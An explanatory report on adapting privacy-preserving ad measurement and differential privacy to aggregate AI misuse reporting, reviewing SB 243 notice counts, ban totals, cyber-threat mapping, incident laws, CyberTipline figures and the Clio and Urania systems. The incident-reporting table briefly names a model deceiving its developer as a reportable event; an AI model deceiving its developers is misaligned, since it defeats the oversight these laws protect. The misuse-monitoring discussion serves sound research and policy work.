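# Privacy-preserving ad measurement as a model for reporting AI misuse to regulators

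## Why browsers report totals, and what regulators want to know about AI misuse

Privacy-preserving ad measurement is a set of techniques for telling advertisers how many people bought something after seeing an ad, without telling them who they were. Browser makers and advertising companies have developed these techniques since the late 2010s, as browsers shut off the tracking that advertisers had relied on. Little in the techniques is specific to advertising. They combine private events from many people's lives into a total that somebody else can use.

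Companies that run AI models for users, called developers here, also hold many private events, in their case conversations. Governments have reason to ask how many of those conversations serve fraud, hacking or other harm. A developer could in principle answer with a misuse count, the number of conversations or accounts that fell into a defined category of harm over a stated period.

### Third-party cookies

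A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise that browser later. Most pages also load content from other companies, such as ads or videos, and those companies can store their own cookies, called third-party cookies. Suppose one ad company has its code on a news site, a blog and a shoe shop. The browser sends the company the same cookie from all three, so the company can tell that the same person read an article, saw an ad and bought a particular pair of shoes.

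Advertising businesses did this on a very large scale. According to W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the web, they gave each browser an identifier and logged every action of interest against it. Advertisers got faster and more accurate measurement than any other medium offered. They could also use the logs to infer what a person was like, which gave them a reason to collect more data.

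Apple's Safari began restricting the practice in 2017 and blocked all third-party cookies by default in March 2020, as WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* explains. Mozilla's Firefox started with a list of known trackers, which it blocked by default from 2019. Trackers could get round the list by setting up new domains, so Firefox then gave each website its own "cookie jar", as described in Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide*. An ad company can still leave a cookie while someone visits the blog, but it cannot read it at the shoe shop. All Firefox users had this protection by default from June 2022, according to MacRumors' *Firefox's Total Cookie Protection Now Available to All Users by Default* (2022).

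Google, which makes Chrome and also sells a great deal of advertising, said in Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) that it intended to phase out third-party cookies within two years, but only once advertisers had a replacement. It argued that blocking cookies outright would push ad companies towards fingerprinting, a covert way of recognising a browser without them. The deadline slipped several times, partly because Britain's competition regulator thought the plan was anticompetitive, and in July 2024 Google decided to keep the cookies (Fortune, 2024). The following April, it also dropped a planned prompt that would have asked users to choose (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). Google has since retired Chrome's own measurement system too, though it still supports the W3C draft, whose editors come from Google, Mozilla and Meta.

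### One shoe advertisement

Ghazi, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports*, explain Chrome's system using the example of a shoe shop that runs a Thanksgiving ad on a blog. When a reader sees the ad on 18 November, that is an impression. If the reader then buys shoes on the shop's site, the purchase is a conversion. Attribution means linking the two, and this shop links a purchase to the ad if it comes within three days of the impression.

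The blog may already know which ads it showed to a logged-in reader, and the shop may already know its customers. But neither knows that the reader and the customer are the same person. The third-party cookie supplied that link, and Chrome's system protected only the link. Ghazi and colleagues assume that each site knows what happens on its own pages.

The shop wants the link because it has to decide where to advertise next. Suppose 300 purchases followed ads on the blog, and 40 followed the same number of ads on a news site. The shop now knows where to spend its money, and the 340 names would not improve the decision. (Names do have other commercial uses, targeting above all. Ad companies also want data on single impressions to train the models that set their bids, and Chrome offered a noisy version of that as well. So it is measurement that needs only totals, and not everything the industry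 did with cookies.)

Under the W3C draft, the browser stores the ad impression on the person's device. When the person buys something, the shop's page requests a report from the browser. The browser returns an encrypted report whether or not it has stored a matching impression, so the shop learns nothing from receiving the report. The shop sends a batch of reports to an aggregation service, which adds them up, adds random noise and returns only the totals.

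### The regulator's question

A regulator might ask how often people use chatbots to write scam messages, prepare cyberattacks or talk about harming themselves, and whether those numbers are rising or fell after a developer added a safeguard. Tests before release can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on what people do with a model once they have it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments know little about this use and should ask companies for specific data. That data includes the purpose of AI requests, which would let regulators set priorities by how common each use is.

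Evidence of AI misuse is in private conversations stored on developers' servers. Stein and colleagues name user privacy among the main obstacles to using it. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) compares these conversations to bank records, which American law requires banks to keep. He argues that conversations with an AI can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships, so courts may demand stronger safeguards for them than for bank records.

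Some of this evidence reaches the public, mostly as selected stories. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* covers an OpenAI report on malicious use, which highlights several scams, cyberattacks and government-linked influence campaigns that the company disrupted. Cases like these show what people attempt, but readers cannot tell from them how common the attempts are.

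Much of the legal discussion concerns reports on individual, identified cases. De Mello Barreto looks to the American rules for reporting child abuse material and suspicious bank transactions. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that human reviewers refer credible, specific and imminent threats of violence to the authorities. These reports need names because somebody has to act on them. A count can't be used to stop a particular fraudster, but it can help a government decide whether AI-assisted fraud deserves more investigators. The government doesn't need names for that, just as the shoe shop doesn't need them to measure its ads.

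Some proposals do call for totals. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the American digital-rights group CDT asks AI companies to publish summary statistics on use in high-risk areas such as health care. Stein and colleagues suggest that regular reports on AI could be modeled on the aggregated data that payment companies already send to Britain's Office for National Statistics.

### Differential privacy

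Exact totals can reveal private information about individual users, even when the developer publishes no names. If a developer reports that 41 accounts in a small town had conversations about self-harm last month, and then corrects the figure to 40 after one resident closes their account, anyone who knows who left can learn that this person had such a conversation.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of inference. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Call two databases x and x′ adjacent if they differ by one record, present in one and absent from the other. Let M be a procedure that takes a database and publishes a result with some randomness in it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair and every set E of possible results,

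Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε keeps the probabilities with and without the record closer together, which requires more noise.

The town makes a convenient example. Suppose the developer adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. (This is a discrete Laplace distribution, the same family that Chrome's aggregation service used.) Some of the possible results then have these probabilities:

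| Published number | Probability with the resident's account (true count 41) | Probability without it (true count 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 40 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 41 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 42 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The two columns differ by a factor of two in every row, as they would for every number not shown in the table. So e^ε = 2, which makes ε about 0.69, and δ is zero. If a neighbour initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the resident was in the count, seeing the published number can make them at most two-thirds sure. At ε = 0.1, the neighbour's certainty could rise from 50% to about 52.5%. At ε = 3, it could rise to 95%, which is not much protection.

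The allowance δ covers rare results for which the limit on the ratio fails. For a dataset of n people, δ should be far below 1/n, because a procedure that published the whole file of one person chosen at random would pass the test with δ at about 1/n.

The privacy guarantee covers only what one record adds to the result. If the count shows that self-harm is common in the town, people may still draw conclusions about every resident, including those who never used the chatbot. Liu and colleagues count each conversation as one record, so someone with fifty conversations in the data has weaker protection than ε implies.

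### Noise added once, or by every person

In the town example, the developer knew the true count and added noise to it once. This is the central model. In the local model, each person's device randomises its own answer before sending it, so nobody else ever sees the true answer. This removes the need to trust a collector, but it adds more noise to the total.

If 2,000 of a million accounts were used for fraud and ε is still 0.69, the published total in the central model is typically off by about 2. In the local model, each device could send the true answer with probability 1/3 and otherwise the result of a fair coin flip. A fraud account then answers "yes" two times in three and an innocent one does so one time in three, which is again a factor of two. Of the roughly 334,000 yeses that come in, the analyst expects about 333,333 to come from coin flips. She subtracts those and multiplies the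 remaining 667 by three, since only a third of the devices answered truthfully. This gives 2,000 on average, but in any one run the number of yeses varies by about 470 through chance. Multiplying by three turns that into an error of about 1,400, so the regulator would have trouble telling 2,000 fraud accounts from none.

No local scheme can avoid this problem. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) sets out the known results for a sum over n people. The central model can keep the error to about 1/ε whatever n is, while the local model's error must be at least about √n/ε. In the central model, a single draw of noise large enough to hide any one person protects everyone, but the local model needs a separate draw for each person, and a million draws only partly cancel out. An error of 1,400 would hardly matter if 300,000 of the million accounts fell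 into the category, but for something as rare as serious misuse, it can exceed the count itself.

For this reason, the W3C draft has the aggregation service add the noise. The drawback is that some party or machine has to handle the true values, or at least their sum. Cheu and colleagues also describe an intermediate approach, in which a shuffler mixes up lightly randomised reports so that no one can tell who sent which. For a simple count, this is nearly as accurate as adding the noise centrally.

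### How far the parties match

| Role | Ad measurement | AI misuse count |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone who sees ads and shops | Someone who talks to an AI model |
| Holder of the data | The browser, on the person's device | The developer, on its servers |
| Party that adds up | An aggregation service | The developer, or an outside body |
| Recipient | The advertiser | The regulator |

Ad measurement is only a loose model for reporting AI misuse. The developer already has every conversation in one place, so it can add noise centrally without the encryption that browsers need. Unlike a browser adding up shoe sales, it also has a stake in how the number looks. A purchase is a fact in the shop's records, whereas a person or system has to judge whether a conversation amounts to fraud. A misuse count also has no equivalent of attribution, which would require linking a conversation to a later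 crime.

No published proposal appears to apply the advertising designs to reports on AI misuse, so the comparison is analysis rather than a description of an existing programme. The nearest work applies similar tools to AI use in general. In 2024 Anthropic built a system that groups conversations by topic without people reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents this system as a platform for safety and governance as well as research, but it has no formal privacy guarantee. Google's Urania adds one, and five of its authors also worked on the analysis of Chrome's ad reports. Liu and colleagues mention in passing that such a system could help a company detect uses that break its safety policies, while Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, write about improving platforms. Google has also run a model inside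 protected hardware to sort transcripts from its Recorder app into topics. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, only noisy sums leave the hardware, and they go to Google.

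## What AI developers already report to authorities

AI developers already publish totals on harmful use, report serious incidents, and refer identified people to the police or child-protection bodies. A referral lets the police visit someone, an incident report lets an agency find out what went wrong, and a total should show how common a problem is. But people also add up individual reports and treat the sum as a measure of how common the harm is, which can be badly misleading.

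### California's count of crisis notices

Among existing laws, California's SB 243 probably comes closest to requiring a count of AI misuse. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which includes showing them a notice that points to a crisis line. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued in the preceding calendar year, and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office posts data from the reports on its website.

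An earlier draft of the law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in their users. The final law requires them to count their own responses instead. Operators must still use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the annual report does not require those measurements. OpenAI has published estimates of the share of its users who show signs of crisis.

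Notices are easier to count consistently than expressions of suicidal thoughts. An operator can record whether it showed a notice, just as a shop can record whether it sold a pair of shoes, but two operators could disagree about whether a user was expressing suicidal thoughts or quoting a song. The software that decides when to show the notice still has to make that judgement, and the reported number doesn't show how well it does so.

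The number of notices an operator reports doesn't show how often its app responded to someone in distress. Suppose 10,000 conversations a year on one app involve suicidal thoughts. In the first year, the app shows the notice in 5,000 of them and in 5,000 others where the user was writing a crime novel or asking about the news. The next year, better software catches 9,000 of the real cases and raises only 1,000 false alarms. The operator reports 10,000 notices in both years, although the app responded to 4,000 more conversations with someone in distress in the second. The number could also halve because the software got worse at detecting suicidal thoughts, so a state that treated a low number as good news would be rewarding operators for not showing the notice.

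The law requires operators to count notices rather than people, so one user can account for dozens. The count isn't limited to users in California. Operators don't have to report how many users or conversations they had, and they can't volunteer those figures in the report, which may include "only the information listed". Without them, the office can't tell whether a large number of notices comes from a troubled group of users or just from a popular app.

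To protect privacy, the law bars identifiers and personal information about users, but it does not require noise or set a threshold. This hardly matters for a single yearly total from a large operator, because learning that a company issued 48,213 notices reveals nothing about a particular user. It could matter for an app with thirty users who know each other, whose operator would have to report a 1 as a 1. It would matter much more if the state later required figures by county or age group, since those would produce many small counts like the one in the small-town example.

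### Eleven million banned accounts

Some developers also publish totals for the accounts they ban. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the first half of 2026 on its transparency hub, and Anthropic (2025) gives them for the first half of 2025.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |

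For the six months in between, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, so the number rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. This doesn't show that misuse rose as much, because Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, and it also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or its rules on which countries may use Claude. In August 2025 the hub listed only violations of the usage policy. The other reasons had appeared by January 2026, though the company may have banned people for them all along. A campaign against users in unsupported countries would raise the total just as a wave of fraud would, and readers couldn't tell which had happened. A person who opens a new account after each ban is also counted each time they are banned.

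Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 11% of the number of appeals, up from about 3% a year earlier. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans, but that is closer to a minimum than to an error rate, because few banned users appealed. The 11% is probably too high as an estimate for all bans, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The real error rate could be between these two figures or outside them. To find it, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans.

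European law already imposes a common format on some of these totals. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their content moderation using standard templates. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law's scope. These include the blocking of harmful web addresses, which Anthropic's search provider does at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic says the format isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai. A shared template should make companies easier to compare, but this one shows regulators only part of what people do with a chatbot.

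### What 832 attackers can show

Anthropic has published far more detail about a small group of banned users than a total of bans provides. Its report *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that 560 of the accounts (67%) had used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means working from one compromised machine towards others deep inside a network.

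*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the analysis, explains that the 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned. The company selected them because it knew enough about their activities to map them. Even with this selection, the accounts can show that certain kinds of misuse happen, which is useful to people who defend networks. At least 54 accounts got help with lateral movement, and at least one attacker had Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself.

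The 832 accounts don't show what share of all attackers do these things. Someone who worked for weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left much more to map than someone who asked two vague questions before being banned. That may partly explain why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, although attackers may also prefer it. No one can scale the 832 up to a national figure either, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it banned for cyber activity in total.

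Trends within the group also need careful interpretation. Anthropic gave each account a risk score, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also see more attackers asking for help with work inside networks they have already entered. The score depends partly on Anthropic's misuse classifiers, models that label conversations as harmful, so updating the classifiers could change the score even if attackers behaved the same way. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence consists of shares of a selected group, which can rise even if the number of attackers falls.

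### Incident reports

Incident-reporting laws mostly cover rarer and more serious events. California's reporting requirement is in SB 53, its law on frontier models (those trained with the most computing power). New York's is in the RAISE Act, and the EU's is in the AI Act. China has rules on generative AI services and separate rules on cybersecurity incidents.

| Place and start date | What triggers a report | Deadline |
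|---|---|---|
| California, January 2026 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after developers lose control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, January 2027 | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours |
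| EU, August 2025, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| China, August 2023, for generative AI services | The provider finds illegal content, or finds a user engaged in illegal activity | No fixed number of days |
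| China, November 2025, for network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | Four hours for most operators, one hour for critical infrastructure |

Everyday misuse would rarely trigger the American reporting duties. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a gang used a chatbot to write ten thousand scam emails, the developer would not have to report it under that law. The European definition could cover a fraud that did serious harm to property, but someone would first have to connect the loss to the model.

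China's rules on generative AI come closer to covering ordinary misuse, because a user's illegal activity triggers the duty to report. But the provider reports what it has found about a particular user, so the report is more like a referral than a statistic. Providers that look less hard for illegal activity will also find less of it to report.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incident reports each year. The summary will cover events that should be very rare, so a year with no incidents would be good news about catastrophes but would not show whether AI-assisted fraud had increased.

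### Referrals to the police

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) describes the process in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review them in context. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't specified a target, a method and a time.

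One case that OpenAI cited involved a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the authorities held the man for 54 days. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The methods from ad measurement are no use here, because the details of a conversation may decide whether someone goes to prison.

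The privacy techniques used in ad measurement could apply to OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals, but the noise they add would be a smaller problem than the information OpenAI left out. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. It also didn't say which countries received them or how many led to arrests. If OpenAI reports 400 referrals next time, that could mean that more people are planning violence, more people are using ChatGPT, or staff are referring cases they would previously have let go.

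OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company hasn't committed to particular statistics. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. If OpenAI counted ended chats, the total would start at zero and rise as the feature reached more users, whether or not anyone's behaviour had changed.

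AI developers also disclose information when governments request it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These totals mainly reflect what investigators were working on, and a rise could mean only that more police forces had learned they could request this data.

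### The child-protection tipline

AI developers send far more individual reports to the CyberTipline than to any other channel. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs it for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079.

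NCMEC also counts tipline reports with some connection to generative AI. It received 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The more than twentyfold increase from 2024 to 2025 does not by itself show that the use of AI to abuse children grew as much.

Most of the rise came from Amazon checking its own training data. Its AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which NCMEC says concerned possible abuse material in datasets for training AI. Amazon had scanned the data with hash matching, which turns each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Each match could produce a report even if no user had asked an AI model for anything, so a company that scans more data is likely to send more reports.

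The count was misleading well before the year ended. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes how the *New York Times* and NCMEC itself publicised a sharp increase in the first half of 2025 without explaining what the reports contained. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the nearly half a million reports in those months, and it later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The images were of real victims, but most readers would have assumed the opposite from a figure labelled as AI-related. Amazon's reports were also of little use individually. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company told NCMEC when it set up the channel in 2024 that its reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on.

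Without Amazon's, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, still six times the 2024 total, but they cover very different things. NCMEC's *The work never stops* lists more than 12,000 that again concern material found in training data. Over 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and another 30,000 or more concern users who tried to generate it by uploading a file. For more than 200,000, NCMEC couldn't determine what part AI had played, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). So the reports that clearly describe users making or holding such material are about half of one percent of the 1.5 million. Even 7,000 such reports is serious, and the headline figure obscured them. The true number could be a good deal higher, because so many reports were too vague to classify.

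Differential privacy would not have prevented this misunderstanding, which involved more than a million reports. Noise like that in the small-town example would typically have changed the total by about two. The misunderstanding arose because one category covered both a company's scan of old images and a user's attempt to make new ones. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. Those categories would help investigators, but a count of misuse would also need to separate what users did from what companies found in their own data.

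Changes in detection can distort a single company's figures in the same way. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC and described only a search for known images. A year later, it counted reports instead of pieces of content and had added a classifier for images not yet in any database. The classifier accounted for 2,018 of the 15,079 reports and matches with known images for 12,614, so the new tool explains only a small part of the rise. Readers can work this out because Anthropic published the split, which NCMEC's yearly totals alone don't provide.

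### The case for collecting usage statistics

Stein and colleagues want governments to request specific data from AI companies. They wrote before most of these figures existed, but their argument applies to what the figures leave out. They propose that governments combine information on how businesses build models into their products, what people use those products for, and the incidents and wider effects that follow. They argue that a government can't manage a risk well unless it can connect a kind of use to a kind of harm, and that neither usage data nor incident reports show this connection alone.

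Suppose police records of AI-assisted fraud double in a year. The records would look the same in either of two cases. If the number of users doubled while the share of conversations about fraud stayed level, the crime may simply have grown with the technology, and more investigators might be the right response. If the number of users stayed level and the share doubled at only one developer, a regulator would want to know what had changed there, perhaps a safeguard that stopped working.

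Usage statistics show what people asked for, but a scam message that someone drafts may never reach a victim. They also leave out people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no developer can observe the use. If criminals moved to such models, the developers' counts would fall while the fraud continued. The counts are therefore a poor measure of all AI-assisted crime, but they could still show how people misuse the large commercial services and whether a new safeguard there reduced that misuse. To use them this way, a regulator would need to know how many conversations each developer examined and how it identified the harmful ones, but SB 243 doesn't require either disclosure.

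## Turning conversations into events that can be counted

A shop already has a record of each purchase, but a developer has only the text of conversations. Someone has to define fraud, apply that definition to millions of conversations and choose what to add up. Each of these steps can change the total by far more than the noise a developer would add for privacy.

### Defining the category

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a text message telling people to pay a small fee for a waiting parcel. Another user has received such a message and asks whether it is genuine. A bank employee wants ten examples for staff training, and a novelist wants one for a chapter. All four conversations contain much the same scam text. The category "conversations about scams" would include all of them, while "requests for text meant to trick a real person into paying" would include only the first, if whoever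 applies the definition can tell them apart. That isn't always possible, because a fraudster can claim to work for a bank. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot definitively determine what a user intends.

The definition also has to specify whether requests that the model refuses count. If they do, the total measures attempts, and a better safeguard leaves it unchanged. If they don't, the total measures how often the model helped, and it can fall while just as many people attempt fraud. A regulator could use either number, and preferably both, but it could not compare one developer's attempts with another's completed requests.

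A misuse classifier then applies the definition to each conversation. The classifier can be a language model that answers a written question, and its answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. If the question is "What kind of fraud does this conversation involve?", the model may name a kind of fraud even for a chat about a birthday cake. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option and advises researchers not to draw conclusions about harm from questions that lack one.

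A carefully worded question can still fail on new data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote questions for Claude to answer about users' conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to find the mistake. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected bad phrasing had distorted them. A regulator that tested a definition on one public dataset therefore couldn't assume it would work equally well at every company. Even with a good definition, some conversations will be mislabelled,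 so developers would also need to measure the error rate on a sample that people have checked.

### One fraud campaign, four totals

Suppose three people run the parcel scam for a month. They open 20 accounts with one chatbot, partly because the developer keeps banning them. Across these accounts they have 150 conversations and send 1,200 messages asking for scam texts, translations and replies to suspicious victims.

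| What the developer counts | Total | What could change the total while the fraud stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,200 | The group asks for ten texts at once instead of one at a time |
| Conversations | 150 | The group continues old chats instead of starting new ones |
| Accounts | 20 | The developer bans accounts faster, so the group opens more |
| Campaigns | 1 | Investigators fail to connect some of the accounts |

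All four totals are correct. A person who writes a single scam message adds one to each total, so the group looks 1,200 times as large as this person when counting messages but the same size when counting campaigns. The number of messages is the closest measure of how much help the fraudsters got. The number of accounts is closer to the number of people, although here three people have 20 accounts. The police might prefer to count campaigns, since each one could become an investigation.

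The best choice can also change with the technology. An AI agent can do a long series of tasks after a single instruction, so if the group automated its work, 150 conversations could become one. A regulator that counted only conversations would see what looked like a steep fall in fraud.

The developer also has to remove duplicates. If 300 of the 1,200 messages came from someone pressing "retry", the group made only 900 distinct requests. A conversation that involves both fraud and impersonation would be counted twice if the regulator added those two categories together. Twenty accounts that paste in the same prompt may look like duplicates, but removing them would discard the best evidence that one group controls them all. If the group used two companies' chatbots, each company would report a campaign, and a regulator that received only totals couldn't tell that it was the same campaign.

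Some campaigns can't be detected from any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the company's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. This activity would have counted as one campaign but added nothing to a count of rule-breaking conversations.

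The unit the developer counts can differ from the unit whose privacy it protects. For example, it could count conversations while adding enough noise to hide everything any one account did.

### Grouping conversations without a list

A developer can only count categories that somebody has thought of. Anthropic built Clio in 2024 partly to find uses of Claude that nobody had anticipated. A model reads each conversation and answers a question, such as what task the user wants done. Software turns the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups nearby embeddings into clusters. For each cluster, a model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges thousands of these clusters under broader headings.

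Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out private information, and so does the model that describes clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private details.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the finished clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large developer could afford to do this regularly.

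This accuracy doesn't carry over to rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Several clusters may also describe the same behaviour. The parcel scam could be split between "write delivery notifications" and "translate customer messages", so the size of either cluster would be a poor count of the fraud.

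Clio's heuristic protections work in tests but put no mathematical limit on what a description can reveal. They depend on models following instructions, and Liu and colleagues point out that instructions that work with one model may not work with its successors. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider could recover private details from up to 65% of invented medical chats.

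Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Before publishing its pilot data, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users, and it reports that the team could not identify any. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately cover the kind of attacker they had simulated. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. They disagree about how much effort an attacker would make, and with a heuristic system, there is no way to settle that in advance.

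When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results back to accounts, in case they need to ban someone. The privacy tests therefore cover Clio's research reports but not these investigations.

### Adding a formal guarantee

Google's Urania keeps Clio's general plan but adds differential privacy wherever information from the conversations reaches the published result. It works in five steps:

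1. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters, with enough randomness to limit the effect of any one conversation. Software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps the assignments secret.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that then fall below a threshold.
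4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to every count and keeps the most common ones.
5. A model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

In the parcel-scam cluster, the true counts might be 80 for "delivery", 65 for "payment" and 50 for "SMS". Urania might add noise that changes these to 83, 61 and 52. The noise has to be about five times as large as it would be for one keyword, because a single conversation can affect five counts. The model in the last step receives the words "delivery", "payment" and "SMS" but no conversations, so it cannot leak one even if it fails to follow its instructions. This relies on a general property of differential privacy called post-processing, which means that no further computation on a private result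 can weaken the guarantee.

The keyword list needs protection too, because an unusual word could reveal that a particular person had typed it. Liu and colleagues tried building the list from public conversations. They also tried building it from private ones, keeping only words that appeared in enough conversations. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the list, the centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts.

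Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio to see how much privacy reduces the quality of the summaries. They used a simplified version because Anthropic had not published Clio's code. They ran both on a public dataset of chatbot conversations and measured what share of the topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in the private ones.

| | Weakest privacy tested | Strongest privacy tested |
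|---|---|---|
| ε for centres and for keywords | 10 and 5 | 2 and 1 |
| Total ε, including sizes and keyword list | 17 | 5 |
| Share of topics covered | 0.723 | 0.078 |
| Number of clusters | About 3,700 | About 300 |

Without the noise, Urania covered 0.907 of the topics, so most of the loss at the strongest setting came from the noise added for privacy. Even that setting gives weak privacy by the standard of the small-town example. With ε at 5, someone who starts out 50% sure that a conversation is in the data could become more than 99% sure.

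The losses were also uneven. When Liu and colleagues lowered the ε for the centres from 10 to 8 and for the keywords from 5 to 4, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. They suspect that the private clustering excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Anyone using the results to monitor fraud would need to know whether conversations about fraud were being excluded.

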